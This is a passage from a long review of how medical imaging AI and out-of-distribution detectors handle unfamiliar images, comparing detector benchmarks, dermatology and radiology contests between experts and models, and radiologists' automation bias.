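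One objection is that a model told to discuss only the nodule is doing what the user asked when it omits another finding. Shin replies that instructions also cause the human version of this error, because people miss the gorilla when someone tells them to count passes. He adds that the model's response to the open instruction shows it could have reported the finding.

His reply shows that the behaviour is similar, but not that the cause is. People who miss the gorilla generally say afterwards that they did not see it. In the written cases, the model received the emergency as part of the text, so the omission looks more like a decision about what belongs in the answer than a failure to notice. The rib-counting results fit either explanation. Omitting the emergency when told to report only the nodule is also weak evidence of a fault, because the instruction asks for the omission. The omission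 is more worrying when the request is for a detailed work-up, because that request does not rule out other findings and a doctor making it would still want to hear about a collapsed lung. Opus 4.8's results show that a model can follow a narrow request and still mention an emergency, so developers may be able to train models to do this.

A second model can catch such omissions, at least when it has a written description of the case. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original case descriptions and GPT-4o mini's reports, and asked it to flag anything critical that the reports had left out. It found the emergency in all 24 cases with one and raised three false alarms in the 24 cases without one. This is easier than finding a disease in an image, because the description already states the finding.

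The study has other weaknesses. Shin, its only author, used two AI models to judge the responses and only spot-checked their judgments. One of the judges, Haiku, was also a test subject, although relying on the other judge alone barely changed Haiku's results. The study also tested whether models reported a star rather than a disease. In a pilot with real chest X-rays, one model, while counting ribs, omitted an enlarged heart that it had reported under the open instruction, but the judges disagreed too often for Shin to measure the effect.

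Developers have since replaced the leading models in all three studies. A search found no results for late-2026 models on the anatomy benchmark, the questions without images or the rib-counting task, so it is not known whether the newest models do better. They may not, because Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes produced mirages more often than older ones. The anatomy benchmark's images and answers are public and may have entered the training data, so a high score on it would also need checking against unpublished cases.

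## Do detectors flag the images on which the classifier errs?

Vision-language models rarely answered "Unsure" when they had the option, so a hospital that wants to refer doubtful images to a person still needs a separate check, such as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. But researchers usually grade these detectors on how well they recognise unfamiliar images rather than on how well they catch the classifier's errors.

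### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly and still get a familiar one wrong. Unfamiliarity guarantees a wrong answer only when the image shows something missing from the classifier's list of possible labels.

Suppose a classifier reads 800 scans from its usual machine and gets 40 wrong (5%), then reads 200 from a new machine and gets 30 wrong (15%). A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would refer all 200 scans from the new machine, leaving 40 errors in 800 answers, an error rate of 5%. Another method might be unable to tell the machines apart but good at spotting doubtful answers. If it refers 200 scans that include 50 of the 70 errors, only 20 errors remain, and the error rate is 2.5%. The first method would still score far higher than the second on a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images.

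Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found this kind of reversal in real ultrasound scans. Their main classifier sorted scans into four standard views of the fetus: abdomen, brain, thigh bone and chest. They also trained networks on the same scans to identify the scanner model, the image type or the mother's weight group. They trained five networks for each combination of the four tasks with eight ways of measuring a network's uncertainty, 160 networks in all.

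They then tested whether high uncertainty picked out two kinds of unfamiliar scan. The first kind showed the same four views but came from another site or from African clinics with less advanced scanners. The main classifier was less accurate on scans from the other site and least accurate on the African scans. With almost every measure of uncertainty, the networks trained to identify the scanner flagged these scans best. The second kind showed views other than those four. The networks trained on the four views were by far the best at flagging these when they came from the original collection, but the scanner networks did slightly better on those from the other site, perhaps because some of them came from different probes or settings.

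Finally, Wong and colleagues let the main classifier abstain when uncertainty was high and measured its accuracy on the remaining scans. At both the other site and the African clinics, accuracy was generally higher when they used the classifier's own uncertainty than when they used that of the scanner networks, although the scanner networks were better at recognising the images as unfamiliar. This is probably because a network sensitive to the scanner flags many scans that the main classifier can read.

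Wong and colleagues conclude that a hospital needs a detector that recognises unfamiliar images if it wants to notice when incoming images have changed, but one that picks out the classifier's errors if it wants to decide which patients' scans to refer. Their abstention test included only the four listed views, so it doesn't show which detector is best when some scans show something else.

### What the scores measure

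Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors do not reliably recognise unfamiliar images. Some detectors measure whether an image's features in the network are far from those of the training images, while others use the network's output to measure whether it is uncertain between the listed classes. Both kinds can miss an unfamiliar image, because its features may be close to those of the training images and the network may confidently assign it to a listed class.

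In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on photographs of dogs. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 54%.

Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand everyday categories. To estimate the best result any detector could get from a network's features, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real developer would not have the unfamiliar ones. On the hardest set, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect even with the largest network, which had learned from images across the internet. This test does not show that the shortfall is irreducible, as they claim, because their classifier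 could draw only a straight boundary, and a more flexible one might have done better. The network's earlier layers may also contain information that its final features lack.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, developers have difficulty isolating it. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. To choose the right directions, a developer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like.

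Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network may reasonably give no single class a high score. Output scores barely separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 60%. Networks also gave pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, confidence scores as high as those for familiar photographs.

Only the misplaced confidence is a serious problem for referral, because an output score does not flag the error when the classifier confidently names the wrong disease. A score that confuses doubt with unfamiliarity can still be useful. If a lesion could plausibly be either of two listed diseases, the classifier is fairly likely to be wrong, and a doctor should look at the lesion even though it is familiar.

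Better models of the familiar images would not necessarily solve this. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in familiar images and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A perfect model of the familiar images assigns low probability to values far from 0 in either direction, so the detector flags −3 as readily as 3, even though a value of −3 almost certainly comes from a familiar image. This detector has an AUROC of about 86%, whereas flagging only high values would achieve 92%. Choosing that better rule requires knowing that unfamiliar images tend to have higher values, which cannot be learned from the familiar images alone.

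Adding familiar training images can even make some detectors worse. Li and colleagues built a classifier that averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights, so that disagreement among the predictions could serve as a warning. As they added familiar images, the plausible sets of weights became more alike, and the classifier became worse at flagging unfamiliar images.

Training a classifier to be uncertain about outliers can also cause errors. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier of small everyday photographs this way, its accuracy on altered pictures of its own classes fell by more than 10%. They recommend that developers decide whether a classifier should cope with a change, such as a new hospital's scanner, or flag it.

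Anthony and colleagues give a reason to flag some images even when the classifier gets them right. If ink hides the edge of a mole, the photograph may no longer contain enough information for a diagnosis. A correct answer is then partly luck, and a doctor would want to know that. This justifies referring damaged or obscured images, but it is a weaker reason to refer every scan from a new machine when the classifier reads those scans well.

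### Which detectors lead on which images

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on three medical tasks, using 14 sets of images in total. One classifier sorted patches of tissue into dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and neither. Another named the instrument in video frames from gallbladder operations. The third was the Alzheimer's classifier for brain scans. The table shows AUROCs on near-OOD images (the hard ones), such as other tumours and species, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or large tumours. The last column gives the average FPR at 95%.

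| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 92% | 97% | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| ViM (features and raw class scores) | 63% | 81% | 98% | 81% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 63% | 76% | 96% | 79% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62% | 55% | 98% | 72% | 63% |
| Top softmax probability | 56% | 50% | 54% | 53% | 92% |
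| Energy | 57% | 40% | 49% | 49% | 92% |

The top result is less impressive than it looks. The method weights each layer of the network using examples of familiar and unfamiliar images, which Gutbrod and colleagues took from the same collections as the test images. The method also seems to respond mainly to changes in equipment. It was almost perfect on tissue from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse on a different type of cell from the same species, scanner and institution as the training images. It might therefore give little protection to a patient at the hospital that trained the classifier if the patient's disease is not on the classifier's list.

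The output scores did badly because the classifiers were often more confident about unfamiliar images. When the surgical classifier predicted a grasper, a tool for holding tissue, its average probability was 79% in familiar frames and 94% in frames from robotic surgery on pigs. Output scores tend to do better than feature-based ones on everyday photographs, so a ranking from ordinary image benchmarks would have misled a hospital choosing a detector.

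The order also changed when the classes stayed the same but the images looked different. On frames with surgical smoke, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of only 34%, so it tended to rate smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that the smoke often lies away from the instrument, so it may barely affect a network trained to recognise instruments. If the instrument remains visible, the classifier may well name it correctly, in which case failing to flag the frame does no harm. The benchmark still counts this as a failure, because it measures how well detectors separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The three classifiers also made many errors on familiar images, where their F1 scores were only 74–82%, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not flag those errors.

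People cannot easily predict which images will be hard for a detector. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network on photographs of apple leaves, labelled as healthy or as having one of four diseases, and tested detectors on pictures of cars, textures and flowers. He expected flowers to be the hardest because they look most like leaves, but cars were about as hard for most methods, as measured by AUROC.

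| Method | Unfamiliar pictures in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | None | 48% | 78% | 42% |
| Energy | None | 52% | 78% | 40% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | None | 75% | 84% | 79% |
| WOODS | 1,600, mixed with unlabelled leaves | 78% | 87% | 76% |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600 | 87% | 93% | 83% |
| Energy with outlier training | 1,600 | 94% | 94% | 95% |
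| Extra class for "other" | 1,600 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Replacing softmax with a separate output for each class helped considerably without requiring any unfamiliar pictures. The probabilities no longer have to sum to one, so the network can give every class a low probability. The change did not reduce accuracy on the leaves, which stayed between 92% and 94% for all the methods.

Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound rather than a fair competitor because it needs labelled examples of unfamiliar pictures, but outlier exposure and the energy method with outlier training used the same 1,600 pictures, also labelled as unfamiliar. A better reason to be cautious about the extra class's results is that all three test sets look very different from close-up photographs of apple leaves. Li and colleagues added an extra class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers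 as the "other" examples. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other", but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Shah did not test apple leaves with unlisted diseases, which growers would most need to recognise. His results also come from one small, single-author study with some inconsistencies. For example, the AUROC for the softmax score on flowers is 58% in the text but 42% in the results table.

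### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

To find a pattern in what detectors miss, Anthony and colleagues recorded the colour of the ink marks or colour charts in 11,355 images and tested 40 detectors, with 3,795 combinations of settings, on seven benchmarks. Their skin classifier had not seen ink or charts during training. Most detectors did better when the ink or chart was close in colour to a lesion, although black ink might seem easier to flag as unfamiliar because it looks less like a reddish-brown lesion than red ink does. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 77% for red ink and 64% for green, purple and black ink. Anthony and colleagues call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after the gorilla film.

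On real ink and charts, detectors that used features from inside the network lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the colour was unlike a lesion, while those that used its output or final features lost 1.5 points. The second group was not better overall, because its published AUROCs were higher on average for ink unlike a lesion (71% against 63%) but lower for charts unlike a lesion (60% against 80%).

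Images with red ink might differ from the others in more than colour, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts. When they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, it rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. These changes are small, but only the charts' colour differed, so colour itself must affect detection. The much larger gap for ink is less certain, because only 22 images had red ink alone.

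Anthony and colleagues used chest X-rays to test whether the effect depends on the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. They trained one group of networks to recognise an enlarged heart in normal X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another group on copies with the heart darkened. They then added squares of varying brightness, covering 1% of the image, to new X-rays. For the networks trained on bright hearts, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. For those trained on dark hearts, it was 4.3 points lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

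The factory results are weaker. On pills, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 93% for red ink and 86% for yellow, but there were only 18 images. On metal nuts, its AUROC was 71% for ink classed as similar to the nut and 37% for ink classed as dissimilar, with eight images of each. The paper is inconsistent about whether black or blue ink was the similar one. In its measurements, both colours are almost equally far from the nut's colour, so similarity of colour is unlikely to explain the gap between 71% and 37%.

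The results also depend on the detector's settings. For each kind of ink or chart, Anthony and colleagues reported the settings that worked best on it, which a hospital could not know in advance. When the Mahalanobis distance was computed on some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

Some of the ink that detectors missed was in images that the skin classifier often misdiagnosed. The classifier's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on familiar images, and 9 points lower with black ink. The lesions themselves may account for part of the drop, since doctors often mark suspicious ones. Across the four ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink. Four colours are too few to infer much about the general relationship, but the result gives no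 reason to assume that the most harmful ink is the easiest to detect.

### Why black ink can look ordinary to a detector

Anthony and colleagues base their explanation for feature-based detectors on the fact that many of them give less weight to directions in which familiar images vary a lot. Suppose the features of skin photographs have a variance of 100 along a direction that reflects colour and 1 along another, and the detector divides each shift by the square root of the variance. Black ink shifts an image by 10 along the colour direction, which counts as 10/√100, or 1. Red ink shifts it by 3 along the other direction, which counts as 3/√1, or 3. The detector therefore rates the red ink as more unusual, although the black ink changed the features more.

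In a real network, the directions that best distinguished the ink colours tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47). Anthony and colleagues then found the five directions most sensitive to the colour of the charts and removed them before measuring the Mahalanobis distance on images with ink. The AUROC for green, purple and black ink rose from 64% to 76%, while that for red ink stayed at about 77%. This is good evidence that those directions were partly responsible for the weaker detection of green, purple and black ink.

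Finding the directions to remove, however, requires examples of unfamiliar images, and removing ten directions instead of five reduced the AUROC to 54% for red ink and 59% for the other colours. Removing the five directions also made one other feature-based detector worse at detecting every colour of ink. Randomly changing colours during training, a simpler remedy, helped some detectors and harmed others.

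The explanation also does not cover detectors that work without the classifier. Deep SVDD trains its own network, which never learned to diagnose lesions, yet it showed similar losses. The colours in the training images may therefore contribute to the effect whatever the diagnostic task. The heart experiment cannot settle this, because darkening the heart changed both the training images and the region that mattered for the diagnosis. A clearer test would train two classifiers on identical images, one to judge the heart and the other the lungs, and compare what their detectors miss.

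Psychologists did the equivalent when they asked people to track either the black or the white shapes in the same display. The task alone changed which unexpected objects people noticed, and a new instruction can immediately change what a person notices. But a trained network's weights stay fixed, and every pixel enters the calculation. People who miss the gorilla can still count the passes correctly, whereas ink that a detector misses may alter the classifier's diagnosis.

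### What a hospital would have to check

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, and its detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Staff then have to check 60 unfamiliar images and 495 familiar ones. The table compares this with three of the average acceptance rates from Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmarks:

| Detector | Unfamiliar images accepted | Images flagged | Unfamiliar among them | Unfamiliar images missed |
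|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 12% | 583 | 88 | 12 |
| Example above | 40% | 555 | 60 | 40 |
| ViM | 49% | 546 | 51 | 49 |
| Top softmax probability | 92% | 503 | 8 | 92 |

The workload is similar in every row because familiar images account for most of it. How many errors the staff prevent depends largely on which familiar images the detector flags. Suppose the classifier gets all 100 unfamiliar images wrong, along with 4% of the familiar ones, for 496 errors in total. If the false alarms in the 40% example are unrelated to the classifier's errors, about 20 of the 495 false alarms have a wrong diagnosis. Checking all 555 flagged images then catches 80 errors, and the error rate falls only from 5.0% across all images to 4.4% among the unflagged ones. If a quarter of the false alarms have a wrong diagnosis, the staff catch about 184 errors, and the rate falls to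 3.3%. Both calculations assume that the staff correct every error in the images they check.

False alarms may also be more common among patients with rare diseases that the classifier was trained to recognize. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, warn that networks trained on few examples of a disease often confuse it with unfamiliar images. Each such referral would count as a detector error on a benchmark, but it may help the patient, because a classifier is also more likely to misdiagnose a disease when it has learned from few examples of it.

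## Who errs less on unfamiliar images, the expert or the model?

The estimates of how many errors a hospital could prevent by referring flagged images to its staff assumed that the staff would correct every error in those images. The number they would actually correct depends on whether experts read unfamiliar images better than the classifier does. Several studies have tested people and classifiers on the same images, but some gave one side an advantage.

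### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives experts and models the same images, patient information and instructions, including how examiners will mark their answers. Mall and colleagues tested models on mock papers for a British radiology exam, one part of which penalises detailed descriptions of normal cases. One version of their company's model did slightly worse on that part, which they attribute to its tendency to write such descriptions. A doctor preparing for the exam would learn to avoid this, so the lower score need not mean that the model extracts less from the images.

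The expert and the model also need the same information about how common abnormal images are, because expectations about this can change the answers of both people and vision-language models (VLMs). If half the images are abnormal and only one side has this information, the test partly measures that difference.

Finally, both the expert and the model should be allowed to answer "I don't know". Suppose two readers each know the answer for 60 images out of 100 and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The reader who has to answer every time gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average. The reader who may decline gets 60 right and leaves the other 40 unanswered. A ranking by accuracy puts the first reader ahead, although both know the same amount and a hospital would prefer the second.

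Even when a contest meets these conditions, its headline result may compare the average expert with whichever of many algorithms scored best on the test images. An algorithm chosen this way probably owes some of its lead to luck.

### Skin lesions from new clinics

In 2019, Tschandl, Codella and colleagues published the results of an online contest in which 511 readers from 63 countries diagnosed magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions in batches of 30. Just over half of the readers were certified dermatologists. Research groups received 10,015 training images and then entered 139 algorithms. The 27 experts with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.8 correct diagnoses per batch, compared with 25.4 for the three best algorithms.

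The experts trailed the three best algorithms by 3.6% on test images from sources that had supplied no training images, compared with 11.4% on the other test images. LISAvienna, a Viennese life-science network, reports that the algorithms were significantly less accurate on lesions from centres outside the training data. The gap was therefore smaller at least partly because the algorithms did worse on these images, though they still outperformed the experts.

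Readers and algorithms classified the same test images into the same seven categories, but the readers did not have the patient's age, which a dermatologist would normally know. Every lesion belonged to one of the seven categories, so the comparison tested only covariate shift, not performance on diseases missing from the list. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a later study that used the same 1,511 test images to examine how readers work with a newer model.

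### Skin diseases missing from the list

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports on a later contest that included unlisted diseases. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images covering eight diagnoses. The test set also contained scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions, for which the correct answer was "not trained". Teams entered 129 algorithms that used images alone. Eighteen dermatologists classified images from the same test set, choosing from the same nine options.

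| Diagnosis | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Three best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis (sun damage that can become cancer) | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Ordinary mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma (a benign lump) | 50% | 33% | 73% |
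| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

According to the paper's summary, algorithms outperformed experts in most categories. This is true of the three best algorithms, which led in five of the eight listed diagnoses, but the average algorithm was clearly ahead in only two.

On unlisted conditions, the dermatologists did much better than either group of algorithms. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47% of these images as cancers. Their most common answer was basal cell carcinoma, which is pink, like many scars and inflamed patches. A clinic that followed these labels would have performed many unnecessary biopsies. The paper doesn't give the same percentage for the dermatologists, so we can't compare the harm their errors would cause with the harm from the algorithms' errors.

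The scoring gave teams little reason to work on unlisted conditions. The organisers ranked algorithms by their average accuracy over the nine categories, so a program that never answered "not trained" lost at most 11 percentage points. The winner scored 63.6% overall but 1.6% on unlisted conditions, so it averaged about 71% on the other eight categories. Its developers had tried to prepare it for unlisted conditions by collecting their own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts.

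This comparison meets most of the conditions for a fair test. The dermatologists did not know how common each diagnosis would be, and all their practice images came from the training set, which contained no unlisted conditions. But they had seen eczema and psoriasis throughout their careers, so these images were unfamiliar only to the algorithms. The 26% therefore measures how often dermatologists recognised that a known condition was missing from a list, not how they would cope with a disease that was new to them.

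The best algorithm still made fewer errors overall, with 18.95 correct answers per batch of 30 against 15.7 for the average dermatologist. Each batch contained about five unlisted conditions, which implies that the algorithm correctly diagnosed about 76% of the listed conditions and the dermatologists about 58%. If every error counts the same, the dermatologists would do better once unlisted conditions made up more than about 42% of the images. The estimate is rough because the published mix for each batch adds up to 27 images instead of 30.

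These algorithms date from 2019, before foundation models became common, but researchers still use the images. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026) tests a new classifier on them and reports that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, about a quarter, show unlisted conditions.

### X-rays of patients who do not exist

How well radiologists detect fake X-rays can depend on whether they know to look for them, as a 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* shows. According to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues showed 264 X-rays to 17 radiologists from 12 hospitals. ChatGPT and RoentGen had generated half of the images. While unaware of the study's purpose, 41% of the radiologists spontaneously identified AI-generated images. After learning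 that the set contained synthetic images, the radiologists told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%. Four vision-language models scored between 57% and 85%.

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the information raised the radiologists' accuracy from 41% to 75%. The 41% appears to be the share of radiologists (7 of 17) who volunteered that some images looked artificial. That group could include someone who noticed a single fake and leave out someone who had doubts but kept quiet. The 75% is the share of images they judged correctly, and guessing would give about 50%.

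Only the informed radiologists can be compared with the models, because both had to separate real images from synthetic ones. The average informed radiologist scored within the models' range. The top of that range may overstate the models' ability, because GPT-4o, which had produced some of the fakes, also caught more of them than the other three models. To match the uninformed condition, researchers would have to ask a model for an ordinary diagnosis and count how often it mentioned that the image looked artificial, much as Shin did with yellow stars on chest X-rays.

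Spotting a fake is also a different skill from diagnosing an unfamiliar image. An accurate fake image of a broken wrist looks like a real one, so a classifier that calls it a fracture has not failed as a skin classifier does on psoriasis.

### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared five general-purpose AI models with four certified radiologists and four trainees on 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans chosen for their difficulty. Each participant and model gave one diagnosis per image, as specific as possible. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%.

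All the readers had to commit to one diagnosis without a patient history. The models' instructions prohibited them from expressing uncertainty, so the test could not show whether a model would have identified the cases it was likely to get wrong. Four radiologists are also too few to show how much experts vary.

When Datta and colleagues read GPT-5's written reasoning, they found that the model tended to diagnose rare chest conditions, such as malformed blood vessels in the lung, as common emergencies like pneumonia. They suggest this may be because such emergencies are more plentiful in public training data, but they don't claim to have established the cause. Similarly, VLMs tend to report five fingers on a six-fingered hand.

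Two months later, the same group tested a newer model on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that the model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The title's claim depends on an overall score of 45% for the trainees, which does not fit the original paper's other figures. The trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, so their overall score should be at least 53%. Weighted by the number of cases, their average is about 56%, so Gemini 3.0 Pro may only have matched the trainees.

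The second version, from July 2026, compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases and let them decline to answer, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Models and radiologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A correct answer given with high confidence earned full points, an equally confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists' accuracy.

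Each of the 200 cases is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 2,000. Suppose two readers have the same raw accuracy, each diagnosing 120 cases correctly with full confidence. One gives fully confident wrong answers on the other 80 and scores 1,200 − 800, or 400. The other gives 30 such answers, says "I don't know" 50 times, and scores 1,200 − 300, or 900. The 231-point gap between the radiologists and Claude Fable 5 could therefore come from as few as 23 cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the radiologists said "I don't know".

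The penalty is still mild by medical standards. A confident error loses only as many points as a correct answer gains, so a doctor gains on average by answering whenever the diagnosis is more likely right than wrong. In the earlier example, where an error cost £400 and a referral cost £20, the classifier should answer only if it had at least a 95% chance of being right. If the lower confidence levels also gain and lose equal amounts, the scoring rewards exaggerated confidence. A doctor who reports moderate confidence in a diagnosis that is 60% likely to be right would score lower, on average, than one who claims to be certain.

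Experts do not always know when they are likely to be wrong either. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, describes an Israeli study in which professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly but remained very confident. Under a score like RadLE's, anyone who answered every such case with the same high confidence would finish below zero. The radiologists' lead on RadLE 2.0 may therefore depend on who took part and which cases they read. When The Decoder published its report, the research team had announced a full scientific paper but not yet published it.

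Most of the models trained specifically for medicine did badly on RadLE 2.0, because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. Mall and colleagues report better results for specialised models on the mock exam papers, where their company's radiology models passed some sheets and none of the general-purpose models passed any. The company was testing its own product, and it compared the models with a pass mark set for human candidates, not directly with radiologists.

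### Hard cases and unfamiliar cases

RadLE's cases are hard for the models but not necessarily unfamiliar. For the first version, Datta and colleagues accepted a case only if both of the radiologists who chose the cases had seen one like it within the past five years and the diagnosis was clear from the image alone. These rules favour radiologists because they exclude diseases the two had never encountered. One of the cases that GPT-5 got wrong and Gemini 3.0 Pro got right was acute appendicitis, which is among the most common surgical emergencies.

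Combalia and colleagues' contest shows that a classifier can do poorly on images from a hospital that supplied some of its training images. Vienna and Barcelona both supplied training images, but the median algorithm's average accuracy across diagnoses was 68% on test images from Vienna and 49% on those from Barcelona, excluding the unlisted conditions. Including those conditions lowered the Barcelona figure by only 7 percentage points, to 42%. The Barcelona collection was deliberately closer to everyday practice, with more variable image quality, and the study did not report whether dermatologists also found it harder.

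People and models also have difficulty with different things. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude models 839 questions from Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The share of candidates who answered a question correctly had a correlation of only 0.40 with the share of model runs that did. A simulation that assumed the models were better than people by the same margin throughout predicted a correlation of 0.63. These are exam questions, and only some involve images, but the result suggests that test cases for a model shouldn't be chosen by how hard people find them. People find counting fingers easy, for example, yet even the best VLM did far worse than medical students on images of atypical anatomy.

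Whether the expert or the model errs less depends on what makes the image unfamiliar. The best algorithms still had a small lead over experts on images of known skin lesions from new clinics. Dermatologists made fewer errors on conditions the algorithms had never learned, though they still got most of those images wrong.

In both cases, the experts knew the conditions they were shown. In the experiments where chest scans contained an unexpected gorilla or breast tumour, most radiologists missed it, but those experiments did not test a model for comparison. A fair test would give radiologists and models the same scans and the same narrow task, and include a disease outside that task.

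## Do expert review and site monitoring catch the failures that remain?

Experts and models tend to fail on different images, so a hospital may do better with both than with either alone. An expert can check the model's answers. The hospital can also test the model on its own images before using it, then watch for changes in the images or in the model's accuracy.

### When a second reader helps

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the patients who have a disease and a radiologist misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated and either one can flag a patient, together they miss only 2% of these patients (10% × 20%).

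Their errors are probably somewhat related, because some cases are hard for anyone. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The classifier misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the radiologist misses 4% and 36%. Their separate miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but together they now miss 3.3%.

Deferring to the classifier does more harm. Suppose the radiologist's own errors are again unrelated to the classifier's, but she adopts its answer in half of all cases. Among the patients whose disease the classifier missed, she misses everyone in the half where she defers and 20% in the half she judges herself, or 60% overall. The joint miss rate is then 10% × 60%, or 6%.

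If the radiologist makes the final decision, an alarm from the classifier helps only when she accepts it. The table shows the share of patients whose disease goes unreported under each arrangement. The last column is for images unfamiliar to the classifier, where it misses 60% of cases.

| How often the radiologist follows the classifier | Either can raise the alarm | Radiologist decides | Radiologist decides, unfamiliar images |
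|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Half the time | 6% | 15% | 40% |
| Always | 10% | 10% | 60% |

When the radiologist decides, deferring to the classifier reduces misses as long as the classifier is more accurate than she is. Deferring increases misses when an unfamiliar image makes the classifier less accurate than her, and the classifier's output may not show that this has happened.

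Some evidence suggests that people and programs miss different things. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, radiologists had missed 8 of 65 nodules or masses on chest X-rays, and the algorithm found 7 of those 8. The radiologists also found some that the algorithm missed. But the algorithm was designed to detect nodules, so the result doesn't show that a program would catch a disease it wasn't designed to detect.

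Letting either reader flag an image also combines their false alarms. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three programs, each of which detected more suspected lung cancers than the human first readers. But the programs made about 650 to 1,470 false detections per 10,000 examinations, compared with about 20 for the first readers, and someone has to examine and dismiss each one.

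### How often radiologists follow a wrong answer

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured how often radiologists accept wrong suggestions from AI (automation bias). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI for the first reading. For the other three, the researchers made up answers and presented them as the output of real AI programs. They labeled four of the cancers normal and eight of the healthy chests abnormal.

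In two of the three AI readings, the researchers said that the AI's answers would stay in the patient's file, and in the other that they would be deleted. In the last reading, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI answered "abnormal". The table covers only the 12 images that the AI got wrong.

| Reading | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
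|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI answer kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI answer deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI answer kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

If radiologists either copy the AI or judge the image independently, these figures imply that they copied a wrong "normal" roughly 20–30% of the time. The researchers had told them each program's AUROC was above 85%, so they had reason to expect some errors. When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate than without it.

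The study was small, with 20 readings per condition (five radiologists and four missed cancers) after the researchers excluded one radiologist who partly saw through the cover story. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The radiologists always did the reading with boxes last, so its lower miss rate may reflect practice with the images.

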